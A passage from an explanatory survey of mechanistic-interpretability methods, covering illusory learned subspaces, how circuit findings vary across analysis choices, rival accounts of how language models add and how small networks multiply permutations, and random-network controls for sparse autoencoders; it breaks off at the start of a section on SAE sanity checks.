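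When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction they found changed the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups conclude that the residual stream carries the name's position and that the MLP contributes little. They disagree about how to describe a direction that works only under intervention. One could say that the MLP plays no part, or that it contains two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, like the two diagonal directions in the toy network.

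Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, help to explain the cancellation. Let Δ be the change in the state between two inputs and w the gradient of the output. To a first approximation, patching along a unit vector d has the effect

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

and the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the toy network, the two diagonal directions contribute 4 and −4, and h₃ contributes 4. The −4 is not a separate mechanism. One diagonal patch moves h₂ up by 2 and the other moves it back, although the input never changes h₂ at all.

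If w and Δ are at an angle θ, the direction halfway between them has the largest effect. Relative to patching the whole state, it is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

which is 1.5 at 60 degrees. At 90 degrees, patching the whole state does nothing but the halfway direction still has an effect, which is Makelov and colleagues' illusion. A search that rewards larger effects will tend towards such directions. On a movie-review task, DAS with its usual training objective found a direction in a small Qwen model's last state that moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. Training DAS to match the total effect instead removed most of the excess across 14 models. By this standard, even the residual direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

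The sensible baseline for patching a learned subspace is patching the whole activation at the same place. The comparison is fair only if the two prompts differ only in the variable under study. Otherwise, patching the whole activation also brings in unrelated information, and the subspace can do better just by leaving that information out.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) extend the problem to directions that the model does use. They linked a direction that distinguishes one property to a direction that controls another. In Pythia-1B, they used a map slightly more flexible than standard DAS to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English does not have. Standard DAS was much less successful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of map found a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to represent the "carry the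 one" step in two-digit addition. Deleting it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed it, although backup components could have hidden some of the damage.

Another safeguard is to choose subspaces without optimizing for the effect of patching them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible before patching them in the residual stream. This method should be unlikely to select an illusory direction, because the disconnected and dormant parts that such a direction needs would depend strongly on the rest of the activation.

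### Choosing an intervention for the question

| Question | Suitable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rely on this component being there at all? | Zero ablation, checked against optimal ablation | Damage from an unfamiliar value |
| Does the signal that varies between prompts matter? | Mean or resample ablation | A mean that still contains the signal |
| Which components carry a particular difference between two prompts? | Patching with one swapped token, measured by logit difference | Missing components that process other tokens |
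| Is this component enough to restore the behaviour? | Clean activation into a corrupted run | Missing parts that work only together |
| Does the behaviour need this component? | Corrupted activation into a clean run, alone and together with likely substitutes | Redundant or backup components |
| What else does removing it change? | KL divergence | Effects unrelated to the behaviour |
| Which of many components deserve a closer look? | Gradient estimates, followed by patching | Outputs that have levelled off |
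| Does this subspace carry the variable? | Patching the subspace and the whole activation at the same place | A learned direction that creates its own pathway |

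## How much circuits vary across defensible analyses

To find a circuit, a researcher has to make all the choices in the previous section and others, such as how to search for the circuit and how large it may be. Most papers report the result of a single combination of choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices involved in testing a circuit by ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. They also found that small changes to the method often changed a circuit's score substantially, and concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

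### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists can measure this kind of dependence with a multiverse analysis. The researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination (each called a specification), and reports the spread of results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied this method to circuits using three measures.

The Jaccard overlap of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another.

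J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 33%.

The other two measures concern what a researcher would say about the circuit. Suppose that N specifications each lead to a claim, and that n_c of them lead to claim c. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications picked at random lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

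The modal share is the fraction of specifications that lead to the most common claim:

π = max n_c / N

If seven of ten specifications point to early layers, two to late layers and one to middle layers, the modal share is 70% and the flip rate is 51%. Two analysts can therefore disagree about half the time even when a clear majority of specifications agree.

Mahale's interest is legal. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their general logic, and a circuit might serve as evidence. Under Mahale's filing criterion, a claim is fit to file at tolerance α if its modal share is at least 1 − α. A regulator can apply this criterion without deciding which specification is right. But it counts every specification equally, so the result depends on which options the filer lists, and a majority of specifications can share the same bias.

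### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

Mahale studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model has 32,491 edges at the level of detail used. The grid of analyses varied the discovery objective, ablation method, type of corrupted prompt, metric, size threshold, prompt variant and random seed. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and preregistered the plan. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed in the software, which left 15,840 specifications.

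Of these, 7,561 produced a claim, and the other 52.3% did not because no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about whether early, middle or late layers dominate it and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed.

The median pair of circuits had an overlap of 4%, and 73.2% of pairs led to different claims. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of analyses, but even the loosest tolerance required 80%. The second most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. Standardising the metric reduced disagreement the most, but 59.4% of pairs still led to different claims. Standardising any other single choice left that figure above 70%.

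Differences in circuit size account for much of this variation. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit contained in a 10,000-edge circuit has only 0.1% overlap with it. By Mahale's counts for each size, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so their overlap could not exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one. The median of 4% is therefore weak evidence that the circuits conflict. Mahale regards the two most common claims as contradictory, and they do contradict each other as statements about where the behaviour mainly happens. But a small circuit in late layers could also be part of a large one that is mostly in early layers.

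When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, against 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. Removing size from the wording of the claim as well left 27.1%. The discovered circuits therefore carry some information that random ones lack. The averages combine very different cases, though, as a selection of sizes shows:

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
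|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component, so it always leads to the same claim. The discovered circuits with 5,000 or more edges also all lead to one claim. Excluding those sizes, two circuits of equal size lead to different claims about 45% of the time. That is a better estimate than 27.5% of how often two analysts would disagree about a circuit small enough to be a useful explanation.

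The flip rate might also depend on which specifications were discarded. Almost every specification that scored circuits by the damage from removing them produced a claim, but only 22% of those that scored circuits by how well they work alone did. As a result, the first metric supplied 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

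### Noisy scores and sharp cut-offs

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) helps explain why circuits vary so much. A typical search scores each edge on many prompts, averages the scores, and keeps the highest-scoring edges. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean when the researchers measured the effect exactly, and often larger than the mean when they used a fast gradient approximation. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but a small remaining error can still move an edge across the cut-off.

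To measure the consequences, they created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was 80%. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under such resampling is above 80%.

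Changing the method had larger effects. On the greater-than task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations with their median circuit, which had 28 edges. That circuit came from replacing activations with their mean and summing the scores over prompts. Replacing activations with values from another prompt instead gave a circuit of 16 edges and an overlap of 57%. At those sizes, this overlap implies that the larger circuit contained all 16 edges, so the two are easy to reconcile. Also taking the median score over prompts, instead of the sum, gave a circuit of 10 edges that shared only three with the 28-edge circuit, an overlap of 8.6%. All three circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of examples, so their performance gives no reason to prefer one.

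The overlap between circuits was as low as 7.1% for indirect object identification. But those circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of examples, so the differences between them are weak evidence of how the model does the task.

More prompts or a better approximation could reduce some of this instability. They would not help with non-identifiability, where several explanations would fit the model equally well however much data one collected.

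### When several explanations pass every test

Non-identifiability is easiest to demonstrate in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations as a sequence of logic gates, all consistent with its activations.

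Starting from a candidate algorithm did not identify a single explanation. A network could compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The researchers tested two candidate algorithms by looking for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's intermediate steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in edges that do nothing, which would inflate the count. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then has less spare capacity. Large language models perform many tasks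 but also have far more components, so these experiments do not establish how severe the problem is for them.

Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, but researchers can still look for counterexamples. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a set of edges that could do indirect object identification while every other edge carried zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing those edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both got every example right, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%.

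In another test, twenty searches that differed only in their random starting values produced circuits with 6,560 distinct edges in total, and 20 of those edges (0.3%) appeared in every circuit. This measure is strict, because an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit would appear in all twenty only 12% of the time. The comparison of two circuits is therefore more informative.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, but another of their results complicates this. Deleting the first circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. So the second circuit does not work independently of the first. Either the 96 edges they share are crucial, or the damaged remainder of the network interferes with the second circuit. An optimised set of edges also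 shows only that those edges can do the task in isolation. As with the learned subspaces in the previous section, the model may not normally use them that way.

Overlap also depended on what the search required of a circuit. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 34% when each had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, but 6% when each only had to choose the right name. This makes sense, because more circuits can satisfy a weaker requirement. It also fits Mahale's finding that the choice of metric affected claims more than any other choice.

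### Different edges, similar behaviour

Makou and colleagues suggest that circuits with different edges may perform the same computation. They tested this with a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to predict the word that came next the first time. They varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and kept the search method and threshold the same for each model. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits, with average overlaps of 37% to 79%, depending on the model.

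Circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, suggesting some specialisation. To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own, whereas specialised edges should have helped mainly on the words for which the search had found them. The same number of random edges added at most 3 percentage points. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

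Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect specialisation by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and their method detected the difference in both edges and behaviour. It could still miss specialisation within a component or at particular token positions, because its circuits consist of edges between whole components.

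Circuits can also be structurally stable when only the examples change. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models decide whether a sentence should continue with an animate noun. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with something like a storm. In each of four models, they repeated the circuit search with three random seeds, which selected different examples, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 80% to 100%. When they changed the expected answers from common nouns to names, the new circuits overlapped the originals by only about 40% to 70%. They caution that other task formulations or interventions might identify different structures.

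These results seem to conflict with Mahale's functional test, which compared the examples that each pair of circuits got right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but unrelated circuits would also agree on many examples by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Mahale's kappa was 0.015, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

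The studies may differ because they varied different things. Makou et al. and Punzo et al. varied the inputs or the seed but kept the analysis the same within each model. Mahale varied the analysis too. The seed in Mahale's grid also selects prompts, and fixing it lowered the flip rate only from 73.2% to 73.1%. A circuit can therefore be stable when the prompts change and still depend heavily on the method.

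The circuits also differed in quality. Mahale's 10-edge circuits, a third of the total, were right only about 51% of the time when choosing between two names. That is barely above chance, and two circuits performing at chance will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the full model uses. In the models above 70 million parameters, Makou and colleagues' circuits all recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

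The measures of agreement also differ less than they appear to. Makou and colleagues report, without correcting for chance, that pairs of circuits in those same models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Their circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy. Circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, so kappa might be low in their data too. Their evidence for a shared mechanism comes mainly from the transfer of edges between conditions.

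Mahale's result is harder to dismiss for the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate but still had low kappas. The circuits made mistakes on different examples, either because they use different mechanisms or because removing different edges damages the same mechanism in different ways. Applying Makou and colleagues' transfer test to them would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Certified circuits

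Researchers can guarantee a circuit's stability against one kind of change, a change in the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) starts with any search method and a set of examples. It deletes each example with probability p, searches for a circuit using the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component or edge enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the searches. If it is absent from more than that share, the method certifies that it is outside the circuit. Otherwise the method makes no decision and leaves it out.

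The guarantee covers up to r changes to the examples, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that someone changes r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, so the change cannot affect that search. The share of searches that include a given edge can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share started above τ, it stays above one half as long as

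τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

which rearranges to the formula for r. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is only 1. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would raise it to 59, but would leave the search with very little data unless the original dataset was large. The formula also only keeps the share above one half, so repeating the procedure on the changed examples could still leave an edge undecided at the 95% threshold.

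Certification also produced smaller circuits. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit used 13% of the edges and an ordinary one used 30%, and both had perfect accuracy. For the greater-than task, the circuits used 1% and 4% of the edges, respectively.

The guarantee assumes that the search method, metric, ablation and size settings stay the same. It would address the sensitivity to resampled prompts that Méloux and colleagues found, but not the choices that changed Mahale's claims most. Two researchers who used different metrics could each certify a circuit for the same behaviour, and the two circuits could share almost no edges.

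## Two disputes about the algorithm: integer addition and group multiplication

In two well-known cases, researchers have disagreed about what computation a network carries out. One concerns how language models add small integers, and the other how small networks combine permutations. These disputes differ from disputes about a circuit's edges, because two circuits that share few edges may still carry out the same computation.

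### How language models add

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that models add by rotating numbers around circles. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that models combine many simple rules, none of which solves the problem alone. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder latents that resemble the entries of an addition table.

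| Account | Models | Prompts | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | The residual stream, and in GPT-J also attention heads and neurons |
| Heuristics | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | The four basic operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama | MLP neurons |
| Lookup table | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model | 36 + 59, then all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | Latents of a cross-layer transcoder |

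The first two studies both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their disagreement does not come from studying different models.

Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed that GPT-J's activations for successive numbers repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also change steadily along a line. They added a period of 100 and modelled the activation for a number a as a linear combination of nine functions:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

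A circle combined with a line gives a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. To test whether GPT-J uses it, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, patched in the helix fit for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real activation. The rise was 6.13 with nine principal components and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect.

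This is good evidence that GPT-J uses something close to a helix when it adds. The helix is a less complete description of how the model represents numbers in general, because the principal components did better on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

At the equals sign, a helix for the sum a + b also fitted the activations well. MLPs 14 to 18 seem to build this helix from those for a and b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the model uses identities such as

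cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but they acknowledge that they could not isolate this step. Their fits describe what enters and leaves the MLPs, and would look the same if the MLPs got from one to the other by a different method.

Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to find a circuit. They then set each component outside it to its average activation and measured the right answer's logit relative to the highest logit. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the model with every component ablated and 1 is the full model. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for a high score. They then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt. One neuron, for example, was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. They listed the kinds of pattern they saw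 and wrote a program that matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one kind.

Deleting all the neurons of one kind lowered accuracy on prompts that fit their pattern by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, with a smaller effect on other prompts. This confirms that the neurons matter for those prompts. But the researchers had grouped the neurons by the prompts that activate them, so deleting them would probably do similar damage even if they were parts of a single algorithm. Labelling neurons one at a time can also miss coordination between them. A set of neurons with regularly spaced patterns could jointly carry out a rotation, even if each looked like a separate rule.

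Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59 contained several parallel paths. In one, latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" fed a lookup latent for that pair of digits, which promoted answers ending in 5. Other paths estimated the size of the sum, and all the paths together gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" latents, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 + 9 in the units column. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but it gave 91. These interventions support separate paths for the last digit and the size, but they do not measure how much of Haiku's addition the latents explain.

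There is good reason to expect lookup latents. A latent is active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If a latent that receives the two numbers directly is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because its inputs on the first two prompts add up to the same total as its inputs on the second two. Neither 1 + 3 nor 2 + 4 makes 5, so detecting "the sum is 5" takes an intermediate step, which a table of digit pairs can provide. The same argument applies to any neuron with a simple threshold.

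But because of its training objective, the transcoder could learn the same latents even if the model used a different mechanism. A sparse dictionary tends to tile a circle with narrow latents, and could tile pairs of positions on two circles in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues say transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because training rewards preserving information but not geometry, and they use addition as their example. They also call single-prompt graphs "execution traces", which show how a model computed one sum, not how it adds in general.

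Ameisen and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by running all 10,000 sums and studying the connections between latents active on at least 10 of those sums. These connections showed the same progression from latents for the two numbers, through lookup latents, to latents for the sum. This does not address the first problem, because the latents still came from the same transcoder.

### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

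Much of the apparent conflict comes from looking at neurons on different sides of their nonlinearity. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the neurons' inputs, while Nikankin and colleagues plotted their outputs. Suppose that a neuron reads the parts of the helix with periods 10, 5 and 2 as follows:

w(d) = 2 cos(2πd/10) + 2 cos(2πd/5) + cos(πd)

The value of w(a − 6) is 5 when a ends in 6, about 1.24 when it ends in 5 or 7, and zero or less otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(w(a − 6) − 2) is therefore active only on numbers ending in 6. It computes this heuristic from a sum of waves, as in the helix account.

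The same trick produces a lookup table. The neuron

ReLU(w(a − 6) + w(b − 9) − 7)

is active only if a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, because any other pair of digits gives a total of at most 6.24 before the subtraction. A hundred neurons of this kind, one for each pair of digits, could each write the position of the correct last digit on the output helix. Both the inputs and the last digit of the answer would then fit a helix, although no neuron had used the trigonometric identity.

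GPT-J may not work this way, but the example shows that the evidence for a helix is compatible with a lookup table. All the accounts can be right about the representations and units they describe. Ameisen and colleagues similarly call the helix study complementary to their own, although some of their latents, such as one for numbers that start with 95, are hard to describe with periodic functions.

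The accounts do conflict over how a model adds two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models learn a mathematical algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models rely on a collection of rules instead of a single algorithm. One could test this by deleting the neurons most specific to sums like 6 + 9 and then asking the model for 7 + 8, which ends in the same digit. If the model looks sums up in a table, it stores these two separately and should still get 7 + 8 right. If it rotates numbers with neurons that all sums share, it should do worse on both.

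The answer might also vary between models. The helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect its gated MLPs are the reason. A gated neuron multiplies two values computed from its input, so the argument about thresholds does not apply to it. It could also compute products such as cos a cos b more directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that a model might use trigonometric addition as one of several methods.

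### Permutations as matrices or as cosets

A permutation rearranges a fixed set of objects, such as cards in numbered positions. Applying one permutation and then another is equivalent to applying a single combined permutation, which the networks in the second dispute learn to compute. Five cards have 120 permutations. The network takes two of them as input, passes them through one hidden layer, and scores each of the 120 possible answers.

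The two explanations are easier to see with three cards. If the three positions are the corners of an equilateral triangle, the six shuffles are the six ways of rotating or reflecting the triangle onto itself. Each shuffle has a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call such an assignment of matrices a representation, and call it irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations.

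Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices of this kind. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of the two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. For the triangle, the trace is 2 for the right answer and either 0 or −1 for a wrong one.

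In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and architecture but explained the networks in terms of cosets. The shuffles that leave card 1 in place form a subgroup, meaning that combining any two of them gives another. Applying the same shuffle after each of them gives a coset, such as all the shuffles that move card 1 to position 3.

A neuron can use cosets to rule out answers. Give the three positions the values v₁ = 2, v₂ = 0 and v₃ = −2. Suppose that the first shuffle moves card 1 to position i, and that the second moves whatever card is in position j to position 3. The neuron computes

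ReLU(vⱼ − vᵢ)

If i = j, the combined shuffle moves card 1 to position 3 and the neuron is inactive. So whenever the neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that moves card 1 to position 3. In Stander and colleagues' account, a neuron with the opposite signs covers the cases where the difference is negative, and neurons for other starting and final positions rule out the remaining wrong answers.

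Both groups had strong evidence. In a network that combines shuffles of five cards, Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained almost all the variance in the input weights and 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. One was the sign, which is 1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The other used 4 × 4 matrices. The product matrix for this second representation accounted for only 11% of the variance in its neurons, but removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 that guessing would give.

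Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks for five cards and 100 for six. More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most were almost exactly constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation. They argued that the output scores resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that a candidate answer shares with the correct one.

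### How the neurons combine

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that both groups had described real properties of individual neurons but that neither had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not say how ReLU neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues did not say which values v or output weights a network needs.

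The unified account fills these gaps. In the triangle example, v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the positions of the three corners along one direction, which all neurons share. Each of the nine pairs of starting and final corners has one neuron, and no extra neurons of opposite sign are needed. If the corners are one unit from the centre, each neuron's output weight is −1 for answers that take its starting corner to its final corner, and ½ for all others.

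With the values 2, 0 and −2, the right answer scores 4 and the five wrong ones score 1, 1, −2, −2 and −2. These scores are the same for all 36 input pairs, because an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right one. For five cards, the triangle becomes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

This account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, a result that had puzzled them. The first representation needs a set of at least five vectors and the second at least ten. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the first needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

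### A cheap proof as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by asking whether they made it easier to prove that a network is accurate. With five cards, one can always run the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. A good explanation should allow a shortcut:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out the margin by which it prefers the right answer. Under the unified account, one pair of inputs is enough, since the margin is always the same.
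3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

The resulting percentage is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation usually makes the percentage low or zero.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles. Checking every input took an average of 2.20 seconds and gave a mean accuracy of 100%. Using the unified account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed a mean accuracy of 50.4%. That mean combines 45 networks with a guarantee of at least 95% and roughly half with a guarantee of zero.

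Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit the account. In some, the shared direction varied between neurons, and in others, neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. The other 55 had a mean guarantee of 91.7%, which is enough to produce the whole overall mean (0.55 × 91.7 ≈ 50.4), so the 45 must have had guarantees close to zero. Those 45 were still accurate, so they must be doing something the account does not describe. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of their networks.

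The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either. This is only weak evidence against the older explanations. To turn the coset account into a proof, Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything it left open, and they acknowledge they may have been too pessimistic.

A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation than the interventions that Stander and colleagues used. These included swapping the embeddings of the two inputs, which destroyed accuracy, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lowered the loss. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the trivial one and the whole group, so the coset account cannot apply. The results followed the same pattern, so the interventions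 could not have distinguished a coset mechanism from another one.

Lan and colleagues begin their argument for auditing with this dispute, which they attribute to inconsistent methods. The two groups analysed their networks differently, but the task and architecture were the same. The evidence better supports Wu and colleagues' view that each explanation was incomplete.

### What could settle the addition dispute

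In the permutation dispute, the guarantee depends only on the network's weights and its finite set of inputs, so researchers can use it to test an explanation no matter which instrument led to it. An explanation gets a high guarantee only if it accounts for the weights closely enough to predict the network's answers, though a second explanation could do equally well.

A similar proof would be much harder for addition. Running GPT-J on all 10,000 sums is easy, but the third step of the proof would have to bound the difference between the real and idealised models across 28 layers. Even with one hidden layer, that difference exceeded the coset account's margin.

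A more practical test could use the sums that a model gets wrong. GPT-J answers 80.5% of the 10,000 sums correctly, which leaves 1,950 errors, and both groups patched only on prompts that the models got right. If an account predicted which sums the model gets wrong and what it answers instead, the model's behaviour would support that account without relying on a helix fit, a list of neuron types or a transcoder.

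Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B. The failed prompts had more matching heuristic neurons than the successful ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower on failed prompts, so the heuristics account does not yet predict errors well.

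## Testing instruments where the answer is known or there is nothing to find

The permutation networks are small enough to run on every input, so researchers can check an explanation against the results. This is rarely possible with language models, but researchers can still test the instrument by applying it where it should find nothing (a negative control) or where somebody has planted the answer (a positive control).

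| Negative control | Claim it tests | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| The same instrument on a network with random weights | The result reflects something the model learned | Which words are in the text, and how they are distributed |
| A dictionary with random directions or random activation patterns | Training the dictionary found the directions or patterns that matter | Whichever half of the dictionary still trains |
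| Shuffled labels | The activations carry information about the label | Only chance and overfitting |

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In some copies they redrew every weight, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix. In others they redrew everything except the token embeddings. They also used the models as they were before training. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

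A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated the latents. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Among the smallest models, the random networks did worse relative to the trained ones.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a random network still has structure. The network receives the same embedding each time a word appears, so a latent can respond to "Tuesday" and a language model can describe that latent correctly. Random weights also preserve sparse structure. If the activations are sparse sums x = Fz, where the columns of F are directions and z is mostly zeros, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WF)z, which changes the directions but not the sparse coefficients. In toy experiments,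 a random MLP even made its data look sparser.

The SAEs may therefore have described the random networks correctly. But the experiment undermines the inference from "this latent has a good description" to "the model learned this feature".

Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens distinguishes trained networks from random ones. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random ones, whose latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone is weak evidence that a latent reflects something learned, because the noise control had high entropy too. A latent that responds to many different tokens and still has an accurate description is better evidence.

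### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. One baseline froze the decoder directions at random values, and another froze the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

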